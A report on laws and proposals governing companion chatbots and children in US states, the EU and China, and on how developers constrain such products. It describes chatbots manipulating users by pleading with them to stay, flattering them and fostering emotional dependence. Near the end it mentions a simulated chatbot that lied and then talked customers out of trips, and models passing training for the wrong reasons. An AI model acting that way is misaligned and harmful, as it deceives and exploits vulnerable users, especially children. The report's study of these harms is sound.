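| Reminders to children | Hourly | Every three hours, with a break prompt | Every three hours, with a break prompt |
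| Private claims | Actual damages, which a court may increase | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

If an Oregon court counted each message separately, an operator whose companion chatbot sent one girl a pleading message on 50 evenings could owe her $50,000 in fixed damages. She would not have to prove the dollar value of the harm, but she would still have to show some loss or injury.

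Connecticut bases its rule for minors on what a companion bot can do rather than on the provider's precautions. The rule, as described in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), forbids offering a bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Connecticut lists more of these interactions than other states do, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions.

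Under this test, a company can't excuse a foreseeable harm by pointing to its good procedures. But a language model can write almost anything, so someone who knows how these models work might foresee it pleading with a user to stay, even if it never did so in hundreds of test goodbyes. A literal reading of the test could therefore bar children from nearly every companion chatbot. Courts may read it more narrowly, perhaps by asking what a chatbot is likely to do in ordinary use.

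The California Legislature passed a bill with a similar test, *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying he feared that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products at all.

Connecticut's governor signed the state's companion chatbot law on 2 June 2026. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 October 2026, while Tobey and colleagues give 2027.

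### How many states, and what Congress has done

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion-chatbot laws on 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and Tobey and colleagues expected the other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, to start in 2027. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists enacted laws in fifteen states because it also includes laws on other kinds of chatbot, such as those offering mental health care.

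Two major laws have followed, both in states already among the twelve. On 10 September, Newsom signed California's SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots, requires safety plans, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

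New York's S9051B, signed on 28 October, bars twelve categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. These include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The ban also covers users whose age the company hasn't checked. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

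Its definition covers systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", and Bot Mutiny lists no exemption specifically for education. An AI tutor might qualify as a tool for "research or technical assistance", but only if it couldn't respond on other topics. A company selling the same tutor in Seattle and New York would need to check the exemptions in both states.

The total of twelve includes very different laws. Until October, the laws in New York and Rhode Island imposed no special duties towards minors. New York's new law does, which leaves only Rhode Island without them. Bills in Michigan and Pennsylvania had passed one chamber by late August, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one.

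Colorado may be the most useful state for companies that want clearer instructions. Its attorney general proposed rules under the state's law on 11 August, and Tobey and colleagues expect those rules to influence enforcement. By contrast, Gluck notes that Washington's legislature neither defined "directed to minors" nor authorised anyone to write rules explaining it. Companies there may have to wait for a lawsuit to learn what the phrase means.

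Congress had passed no chatbot law by late August, though the House had approved the KIDS Act and a Senate committee had approved the CHATBOT Act. According to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, the KIDS Act would require a reminder every three hours that a chatbot isn't human. That is far less than Washington or Oregon requires, so such a law would help children in states with no rules but could harm children in states with stricter laws if it replaced those laws.

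Federal attempts to override state AI laws have had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he asked for proposals for a federal law that would override them but leave lawful child-safety rules in place.

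### The Federal Trade Commission and the Character.AI lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2022 it announced a settlement requiring Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, to pay $245 million over dark patterns that led players, including children, into unwanted purchases. Existing law can therefore cover a confusing button, but a chatbot that claims to be lonely is a less familiar case.

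In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from engagement. The inquiry gathers information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, but it could reveal the companies' internal tests and the reasons for their design decisions.

In 2024 Megan Garcia brought a case against Character.AI over the suicide of her son Sewell Setzer III, who was 14. The complaint, as summarised in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), alleges that an emotionally manipulative, anthropomorphic chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

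In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including product-liability claims about the app's design. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words, but the judge was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage. The ruling encouraged other families because it suggested that courts could treat a harmful companion chatbot as a defective product.

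No jury decided the allegations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled multiple lawsuits in 2026, and Garcia's case ended in October. Settlements may compensate families, but they do not establish whether the chatbot caused a death or which design choices, if any, were unlawful. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued, alleging that Character.AI collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent and used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model.

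### The sale of Character.AI and its users' conversations

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. The assets to be sold to pay its debts included its users' private conversations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the children had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders.

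According to a court filing that Jones quotes, one such character told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Such a promise can lead users to confess things, but it can't be kept if the chatbot's owner goes bankrupt.

The opening bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the agreement didn't restrict how the buyer could use or resell the data. They wanted the court to at least exclude children's conversations.

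On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won a separate $20 million deal for a licence to some of the intellectual property and certain legal claims. The court has not yet approved either sale and has scheduled a hearing on both for 7 and 8 December.

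The company says that no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to Smirks and Pangs. This is a real concession if the court enforces it, but it doesn't cover chats that current adults wrote as minors, which the attorneys general also objected to selling. It may also miss children who are registered as adults because they gave a false age.

The second gap concerns the AI models, which Smirks and Pangs would also buy. Jones argues that deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, and points to a remedy used by the FTC. In 2022 the agency required WW International and its children's weight-loss app, Kurbo, to destroy models or algorithms built with personal information collected from children under 13. Applying this remedy to Character.AI would require records showing which conversations trained which models. According to the states' filings, the company told its proposed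 buyer that it had kept such records.

None of this is a ruling on manipulation. But the detailed memory that makes a companion chatbot persuasive, of when each user felt lonely and what comforted them, is also valuable to a buyer. A rule against pleading with users at bedtime doesn't protect that memory when it is sold.

### Vague words and free speech

Before HB 2225 became law, the lawyers Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) warned that it combined ambiguous, undefined terms with a right for private individuals to sue. No one can say exactly when praise becomes excessive, so a company that fears being sued may make its chatbot curt with every child, including those who have earned praise.

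Consumer law has always used broad terms like "unfair" and left courts to define them case by case. This is a reasonable approach, but it takes time, and the first companies to be sued will bear the legal costs of clarifying the terms. Published examples from a regulator would help more. For instance, a regulator could say that a chatbot may tell a user "You found the mistake yourself" but not "You're the only one who understands me".

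Courts could strike down parts of these laws on free-speech grounds. Under the First Amendment, a government that restricts speech because of its content must generally show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies supporting it showed correlation, not causation. Opponents of chatbot laws could make a similar argument about the evidence on children and companion chatbots. Gluck thinks Oregon's limits on simulated romance and emotional dependence may raise First Amendment concerns.

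States can respond that they are regulating how a product behaves when a child tries to leave, not an opinion it expresses. They can also argue that a plea to buy a gift is commercial speech, which gets less protection, and none if it is misleading. The judge's ruling in Garcia's case gives them some support, but she left the question open and accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' speech rights. Her ruling also doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a trial court.

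If these rules are challenged, courts will probably uphold some and strike down others. Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is artificial is fairly easy to defend because the statement is true and short. So is banning sales pitches that say a friendship will end unless the user pays. A ban on excessive praise is harder to defend because it requires deciding how kind a sentence can be before it becomes illegal. Washington's law says that if a court strikes down one provision, the rest remain in force. Gluck finds no such clause in Oregon's law.

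### Different rules, lost tools and a duty of care

A company that offers a chatbot nationwide has to follow every state's law. Some differences are easy to handle. For example, showing every user an hourly notice, as Gluck expects some companies to do, also satisfies the three-hour rules. It is harder to reconcile Washington's standard, which is whether the company took reasonable measures, with Connecticut's, which is what the chatbot is foreseeably capable of. Small developers will have the most difficulty, because a three-person start-up, unlike OpenAI, can't afford lawyers in twelve states.

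A national standard would solve this if it were as strong as the better state laws. Until Congress passes one, the variety among state laws has some value, because comparing Oregon's narrow definition with Washington's broad one will show which works better.

The most serious practical worry is that companies will shut children out. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025, before most of these laws existed, so the risk of lawsuits may be enough to make companies do this. Lonely teenagers would then lose whatever comfort and advice a good companion can give. But Washington's law doesn't require companies to exclude them. It allows a companion to listen, comfort and suggest whom to talk to, and restricts tactics such as pleading with users, isolating them and charging for affection. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, remarks that such bills "seek to regulate loneliness".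 That is a fair criticism of the broader terms, but much less so of a ban on charging for affection.

Some of these problems come from listing specific techniques. A law could instead impose a general duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to children from their designs, whatever technique is involved. This would cover the "one more thing" message, the sad face, and tricks that nobody has invented yet. American negligence law already imposes such a duty, and lawsuits like Garcia's rely on it, but those cases usually begin after a child has been hurt. A statute could let an attorney general ask for a company's risk assessment and test results beforehand.

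The argument against a general duty is that it is even vaguer than "excessive praise", and courts would judge it with hindsight. It also tends to require proof of harm, which is very hard to provide for a slow harm like dependence. If a chatbot begged a child to stay, an attorney general enforcing a general duty would have to show how the begging was likely to affect the child, whereas Washington's list requires the company to take reasonable measures to prevent the begging itself.

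The two approaches work better together. A short list could ban the clearest abuses, such as pleas at goodbye and paid affection, without requiring proof of harm. A duty to test for and reduce other foreseeable risks could cover the rest. The attorney general would enforce that duty, so that companies don't face a private lawsuit over every warm sentence. If a chatbot said "I enjoyed our talk, come back tomorrow", the company would have to find out whether the message was bringing lonely children back every night, and change it if so.

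## European and Chinese rules on harm and emotional dependence

Suppose a companion chatbot greets a 13-year-old every evening with "I was lonely all day without you." Whether a law like Washington's prohibits this depends mainly on whether it is one of the techniques the law lists, while the European Union's main ban on manipulative AI depends mainly on the message's actual or likely effect on her.

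Companies can't easily evade a ban on effects by rewording a message. A company that replaced the greeting with "I have something to tell you" would still be responsible if the new message had the same result. The drawback is that somebody has to connect the words to a change in the girl's behaviour, and that change to serious harm. Two newer European proposals and China's rules are meant to apply sooner, partly by requiring companies to prevent emotional dependence.

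### The elements of the AI Act's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, lists practices that companies may not use. Point (a) covers manipulation, and point (b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people.

| Element | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation |
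| Distorted behaviour | People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and make one they otherwise wouldn't have made | The system materially distorts their behaviour |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, which has happened or is reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or another, which has happened or is reasonably likely |

An authority must prove all three elements in a column. Point (b) is easier to use in cases involving children, because the authority doesn't have to prove a manipulative technique or a particular decision that the child would otherwise have made differently.

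Both points cover distortion of behaviour whether it was the system's objective or only its effect. The word "purposefully" in point (a) seems to require intention, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, interpreted it broadly in guidelines published in February 2025. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human raters who reward them, even if nobody at the company planned it. The broad interpretation avoids much of the argument about whether software has intentions.

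According to Recital 29, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, manipulation also includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. A girl who knows that the greeting is a trick but still feels too guilty to log off could therefore be a victim of manipulation.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower.

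### Where the Commission draws the line

The guidelines give examples of systems that meet the test and systems that fall short.

| Example | Prohibited? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A wellbeing chatbot pushes users into exercising without rest or water | Yes, even if the provider didn't intend it | Serious physical harm is reasonably likely |
| An AI toy rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects | Yes | It exploits their age and puts them in danger |
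| A chatbot simulates emotions and draws children into an unhealthy attachment | It can be | Whether severe psychological harm, such as an anxiety disorder, is reasonably likely |
| A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | No | Temporary discomfort is not significant harm |

The smoking example shows how much weight the Act puts on outcomes. The Commission accepts subliminal influence here, even though it bypasses a person's reasoning almost completely, because the result is good for the smoker. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it benefits them will find this too permissive. By the same logic, an AI tutor that made a pupil feel guilty for stopping would be lawful under Article 5 if the only result was more practice.

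Companion chatbots are harder to judge because their harms build up slowly. In its summary of the guidelines, *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, the campaign group 5Rights Foundation welcomes the Commission's recognition that harm can accumulate and that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children. The Commission also confirms that the age-based protection covers everyone under 18. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "significant harm" means.

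A message that is unlikely to harm any particular child can still harm many children. Suppose 200,000 children use a companion, and its evening greeting makes 1% of them, about 2,000 children, seriously dependent. The company could argue that harm to any one child was not "reasonably likely", because each child's risk was low. Point (a) expressly covers harm to groups, which would help an authority answer this argument. Point (b) does not expressly cover it, although recital 29 also mentions groups in connection with vulnerable people.

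In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, refers to the Act's "feeble safeguards". The fine is substantial, but the criticism is fair for ordinary cases of dependence, where nobody can point to a dangerous act or a medical diagnosis.

Other European laws fill only part of the gap. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found no EU framework specific to AI companions, though data protection law and the Digital Services Act may apply. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). But it defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private chat with a companion does not obviously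 do. Under data protection law, Italy's privacy regulator fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no effective age checks.

### A duty to avoid creating dependence

On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the American bill of the same name. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* (2026) aims to protect everyone under 18 from risky digital services and AI systems.

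Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sets out what Article 14 would require of AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use:

- **Relationships.** Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- **Memory.** By default, a chatbot may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
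- **Assessment and monitoring.** Providers must assess the risks before releasing a system and keep monitoring it afterwards.

A separate rule covers chatbots built into social networks, video platforms and games. Companies may not switch these on automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and opting out must be easy. A 15-year-old in Serbia found Snapchat's My AI in her app after an update. My AI would have broken this rule if the rule had applied to her.

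The duty on relationships requires much less proof than the AI Act does. Nobody has to show that a child made a decision they would not otherwise have made, or that dependence led to further injury. But the word "likely" still means someone has to make a prediction, and Roeingh doubts that providers can tell in advance where attachment becomes dependence. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A chatbot can also seem like a friend just by being consistently kind and agreeable, without calling itself one.

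These problems are real in borderline cases, but they are less serious for an AI companion that acts hurt when a child leaves or tells her that nobody else understands her, because a company can see without long research that this could harm her. Regulators could start with such cases and clarify the rules for others as evidence on children improves.

Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the behaviour it restricts. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the duty covers "system behaviours". A provider would have to stop its chatbot from pleading regardless of whether the pleas came from the system prompt or from training. Requiring companies to check for training rewards that favour clinginess would still be useful, because removing the cause is more reliable than filtering the results.

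The weakest provision may be an exemption for micro and small enterprises, which would not have to monitor their systems after release. EU law generally defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A company of that size can run an AI companion with very many users. Because dependence takes weeks or months to appear, the evidence would begin to emerge after release, when these companies would not have to look for it.

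The proposal is also narrower than its supporters suggest. Roeingh describes it as restricting designs that turn companionship into dependence, while leaving companionship itself lawful. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports a broader claim by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

### No minimum age for companions

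The KIDS Act would set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account on most social networks and video platforms. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, parents could open a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, limited to an hour's use a day. The Commission proposed no such age limit for AI companions, so a 13-year-old might be allowed only an hour a day on a video platform but still be able to talk to a companion for hours.

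Galissaire questions whether this difference fits how children use AI. The European Parliament may question it too. In 2025, its consumer protection committee voted 32 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a report that proposed a minimum age of 16 for both social media and AI companions unless parents consent, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

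A minimum age is easier to enforce than a ban on dependence if age checks work. But it would not protect a vulnerable 16-year-old, and it would exclude younger children who use a companion sensibly. The Commission's choice is defensible if Article 14 changes how companions behave. Otherwise, children will have neither a minimum age nor an effective ban on dependence to protect them.

Dreyer reports exemptions for non-profit encyclopaedias and for educational and scientific repositories and services. A public library of lessons should easily qualify, but it is less clear whether a company selling an AI tutor could. Parliament should settle this, because a tutor with a cartoon host that cries can also make children dependent.

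### Should a chatbot remember a child?

Roeingh cites recital 32 of the proposal for the Commission's argument that memory should be limited because persistent memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. A companion that remembers six months of a child's conversations, including her argument with her mother and her favourite song, can seem to know her better than a new friend at school does. Memory can also worsen the advice a child gets. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user before a question, models agreed inappropriately more often. Stored conversations can also remain after a company stops keeping its promise of privacy.

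The best argument against the limit is that it could keep a chatbot from detecting that a child is in danger. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Tuesday that she has thought about killing herself, and on Wednesday asks for help with a goodbye letter to her friends. A chatbot with access to Tuesday's conversation would have good reason to treat the letter as a warning sign, while one without it might respond as if she were moving house and help her with the wording.

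Article 14 allows for this through its safety exception, but the exception is hard to apply because a system can't always predict which remarks will matter later. A joke about not being around next summer might mean nothing or be the first sign of a crisis. A cautious company could store everything in case it became relevant, but it would then hold the same intimate record that the rule was supposed to prevent.

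Forgetting also has everyday drawbacks. A lonely teenager would have to explain her situation again every night, which may be tiring or humiliating. If she had practised asking a classmate to lunch with the chatbot's help, it couldn't follow up the next day. Any AI tutor covered by the proposal would forget that she adds the denominators when adding fractions, unless the rules let someone switch its memory on.

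The rule may also have a loophole. It covers information from earlier conversations, but many companion apps present the whole relationship as one endless chat, so a company might argue that last month's messages belong to the present conversation. The final text should define when a conversation ends, perhaps by the number of hours since the last message.

On balance, the default seems right for companions, provided that the safety exception is narrow. A company could keep a short record of serious warning signs for a few weeks, use it only to direct the child to help, and bar the companion from mentioning it in affectionate messages. The companion could then say "You seemed very low yesterday. Have you been able to tell anyone?" but not "I worried about you all night". It is worth allowing tutors to remember a pupil's mistakes in maths, because this helps her learn and reveals little about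 her private life.

The effect on adults may be contentious. Dreyer reports that services would have to apply the KIDS Act's design duties to all users by default. If this default covers the limit on memory, an adult who wanted a chatbot to remember her might first have to prove that she is an adult.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The KIDS Act concerns children's relationships with chatbots. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which concerns how businesses treat consumers of any age. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

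Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise distorts their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and has broad exceptions. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, so it should cover companion apps.

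It is less certain that a chatbot's sentences count as part of its "interface". A pop-up with a huge "keep chatting" button clearly does. A plea the model writes mid-conversation might, since people operate the product by conversing with it, but the companies will probably dispute this. They could also argue that a free user makes no economic decision when she stays for twenty more minutes, but that defence looks weak because the Commission's 2021 guidance on the current directive already treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision.

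The proposal combines this general ban with a blacklist of deceptive designs that are unfair in all circumstances. Authorities wouldn't have to show that a blacklisted design affected anyone. The Commission could add designs to the list without a new act of Parliament, so it could respond fairly quickly if researchers found a new trick in companion apps. According to the blog, there will probably be a legal dispute over how far the Commission may extend prohibitions this way.

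Several provisions concern minors' money and data. Traders could not target advertisements by profiling someone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, or use profiling to set prices for minors in ways likely to cause harm. Products that price items in a purchased virtual currency would also have to show the price in real money. In products that are aimed at minors or that companies know minors use, such currencies would be off by default until a parent approved them, though a companion could still ask a child for virtual gifts.

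The condition about certainty weakens the rules on advertising and pricing, because traders would have no duty to collect extra data to find out who is a child. There is a good privacy reason for this, but it also means that a company that knows little about its users' ages has fewer obligations than one that checks. These protections will therefore depend on the age checks in the KIDS Act.

Addictive design was one of the problems that led to the Digital Fairness Act. The KIDS Act would also address some of it for minors, as Dreyer lists notifications and reward mechanisms among the features it regulates. The two proposals therefore overlap on features such as the daily login rewards in Replika, Linky and Paradot. Companies will complain about having to follow two laws on one feature, but having both could help lonely adults, whom the KIDS Act isn't designed to protect.

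The Commission itself could investigate certain infringements across the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, the maximum fine would be €30 million.

### How far the two proposals have got

Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on each text and may change it considerably. The Brussels Times' *EU Kids Act draft sparks widespread feedback push to reshape digital childhoods* (2026) reported on 2 October that the Commission had opened the KIDS Act to public comment. Responses were still arriving in December. In *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, supports putting companions and general chatbots in one framework but wants clearer definitions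 and independent verification. Without verification, the companies would largely judge their own risk assessments.

The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act in November, before Parliament and the Council had taken positions on it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. If the Digital Fairness Act takes as long, a child who is 13 now could be nearly an adult before either law protects her.

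### China's rules on humanlike AI

China moved much faster than Europe. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 27 December 2025. It and four other authorities issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

The draft, reprinted in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), covered humanlike services that interact with people emotionally. The final measures, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), narrow this to services with *continuous* emotional interaction. They exclude learning tools, work assistants and customer service that don't involve it. A plain maths tutor is therefore not covered, but one with a character who remembers a pupil's troubles and comforts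 her every day may be.

Three provisions address dependence. Article 8 prohibits catering to users so excessively that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Article 10 concerns purpose rather than effect, and forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 19 is closer to Washington's list. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. This would rule out the "one more thing" message from the farewell experiments.

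After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users how long they have been talking. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, describe this as a measure for people who seem dependent. But in City-Yuwa's translation the reminder applies to everyone, and users who show signs of dependence also get a prominent notice that AI generated the conversation. Judging by the Robovie experiment, the notice may have little effect on the children among them.

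According to GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025), the draft allowed emotional companionship for minors if a guardian explicitly consented. The final measures ban virtual relatives and partners for everyone under 18, even with parental consent. For other humanlike services, only children under 14 need parental consent. For a 16-year-old, the final rules are therefore stricter than the draft on virtual partners but less strict on services such as virtual study companions.

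The Chinese rules require services to have a mode for minors, with time limits and reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending. If a user appears to be at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This differs from the KIDS Act's approach to a child in crisis. The Chinese rules place no general limit on memory, though users can delete their conversations and providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive ones. They rely on an adult to step in, which is usually better than relying on a chatbot's memory of past conversations, unless that adult is a danger to the child.

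The rules also require a good deal of surveillance. A provider can recognise dependence or extreme moods only by analysing intimate conversations, and it has to record users' ages and contacts. Article 8 protects users from manipulation, but it also bans content contrary to "socialist core values". A system built to detect despair could also be used to find dissent, so other countries should be careful about copying the rules as a whole.

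China's fines are much smaller than European ones. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or shut a service down. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch, and app stores must check that they have. These requirements probably do more to enforce the rules than the fines do.

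### The lonely companion under each rule

Suppose the 13-year-old's companion plays a friend rather than a boyfriend or a sister. It sends "I was lonely all day without you" every evening at eight. She knows it is a program, but she feels sorry for it and usually answers.

| Rule | Is the message probably unlawful? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, in force | Not at first | Evidence that serious harm has followed or is reasonably likely |
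| KIDS Act, proposed | Yes | Good evidence that such messages don't make children dependent |
| Digital Fairness Act, proposed | Probably, if a chatbot's messages count as part of its interface | A sales offer attached to the message would strengthen the case |
| China's measures, in force | Probably | If the companion played a relative or partner, it would be banned outright |

Under the AI Act, the first two elements of point (b) are fairly easy to argue. The message exploits a child's readiness to comfort anyone who seems sad, and she stays online because of it. Significant harm is harder to show. No authority would call twenty minutes lost in the first week significant. If after four months she sleeps badly, has given up swimming and panics when her phone is out of reach, the harm may well be significant, but the company will reply that she was unhappy before she installed the app.

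The best evidence against the company would be its own data. Suppose it had sent the message to a random half of its young users and found that they came back more often and slept less than the other half. An authority could then show the message's effect without having to rule out every other cause in one girl's life. It would be harder to prove a case against a company that never ran such a comparison, so the law gives companies a reason not to run one.

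The KIDS Act would reduce that incentive by making the company assess the risk before release. Telling a child every night that the companion was lonely simulates a relationship and gives the child a reason to feel responsible for it, so the company would struggle to justify the practice. The limit on memory wouldn't help the child, because the companion can say it was lonely without remembering anything about her.

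The Digital Fairness Act would be most useful if the message led to a purchase, as "Unlock evening calls so I'm not alone" might. The AI Act might still not apply, because a small payment is not the significant harm it requires, whereas Article 10 does not require significant harm.

In China, the company would need a parent's consent because she is under 14. The ban on excessive catering does not fit the message well, because the message burdens her with the companion's supposed feelings rather than indulging her own. A regulator would have a stronger case under Article 8's separate ban on content that may harm minors' mental health, or under Article 10 if loneliness was part of a plan to make users dependent. She might never see the two-hour reminder, even if she talked to the companion for 90 minutes every evening, or ten and a half hours a week.

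The outcome is different if the child is the one who is lonely. Suppose she writes that nobody sat with her at lunch, and the companion says it is sorry and helps her think of someone to ask tomorrow. None of these rules forbids that reply, although in China a parent would have to approve the service first. Under the KIDS Act, though, the companion couldn't, by default, ask her the next evening how it went.

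## How developers constrain their products

Even if a law forbids a companion chatbot from telling a girl that it was lonely without her, the developer still has to prevent the model from writing that. Developers can intervene during training, in the instructions they give the model, just before a message reaches the user, and in the design of the surrounding app.

### Changing what training rewards

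If preference training has taught a model to please people above all else, the most direct remedy is to change which responses are rewarded. A developer can tell raters to give lower scores to flattery and to pleas for the user to keep chatting, or stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. The developer can also train the model to reason about written rules before it answers, a technique OpenAI calls deliberative alignment.

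Retraining can have a large effect, at least on a company's own tests. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that an update raised GPT-5's compliance with the company's standards on emotional reliance from 50% to 97% in a set of difficult conversations. But a later model, GPT-5.5, failed 44% of CAREBench's prompts on emotional dependency. The tests used different prompts and standards, and a test that doesn't go through the ChatGPT app may miss the protections on teenagers' accounts. Still, a model is likely to do best on a test of the exact behaviour its developer trained it for.

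OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. An unwanted habit can also return in another form, as when the simulated booking chatbot stopped lying and began talking customers out of their trips.

### Written rules and whether models follow them

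Several developers publish rules for how their models should behave. According to *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of such rules, Anthropic trains its models using a "constitution" of principles, and OpenAI maintains a detailed "Model Spec".

In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. According to its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, and take extra care when teenagers ask it to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. CDO Magazine reports that it should also avoid immersive romantic role-play with them.

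OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the benefit of users of any age, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It also promises never to use ChatGPT's system prompt to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. This promise covers only OpenAI's own products, so it doesn't bind another company that builds an AI companion on an OpenAI model.

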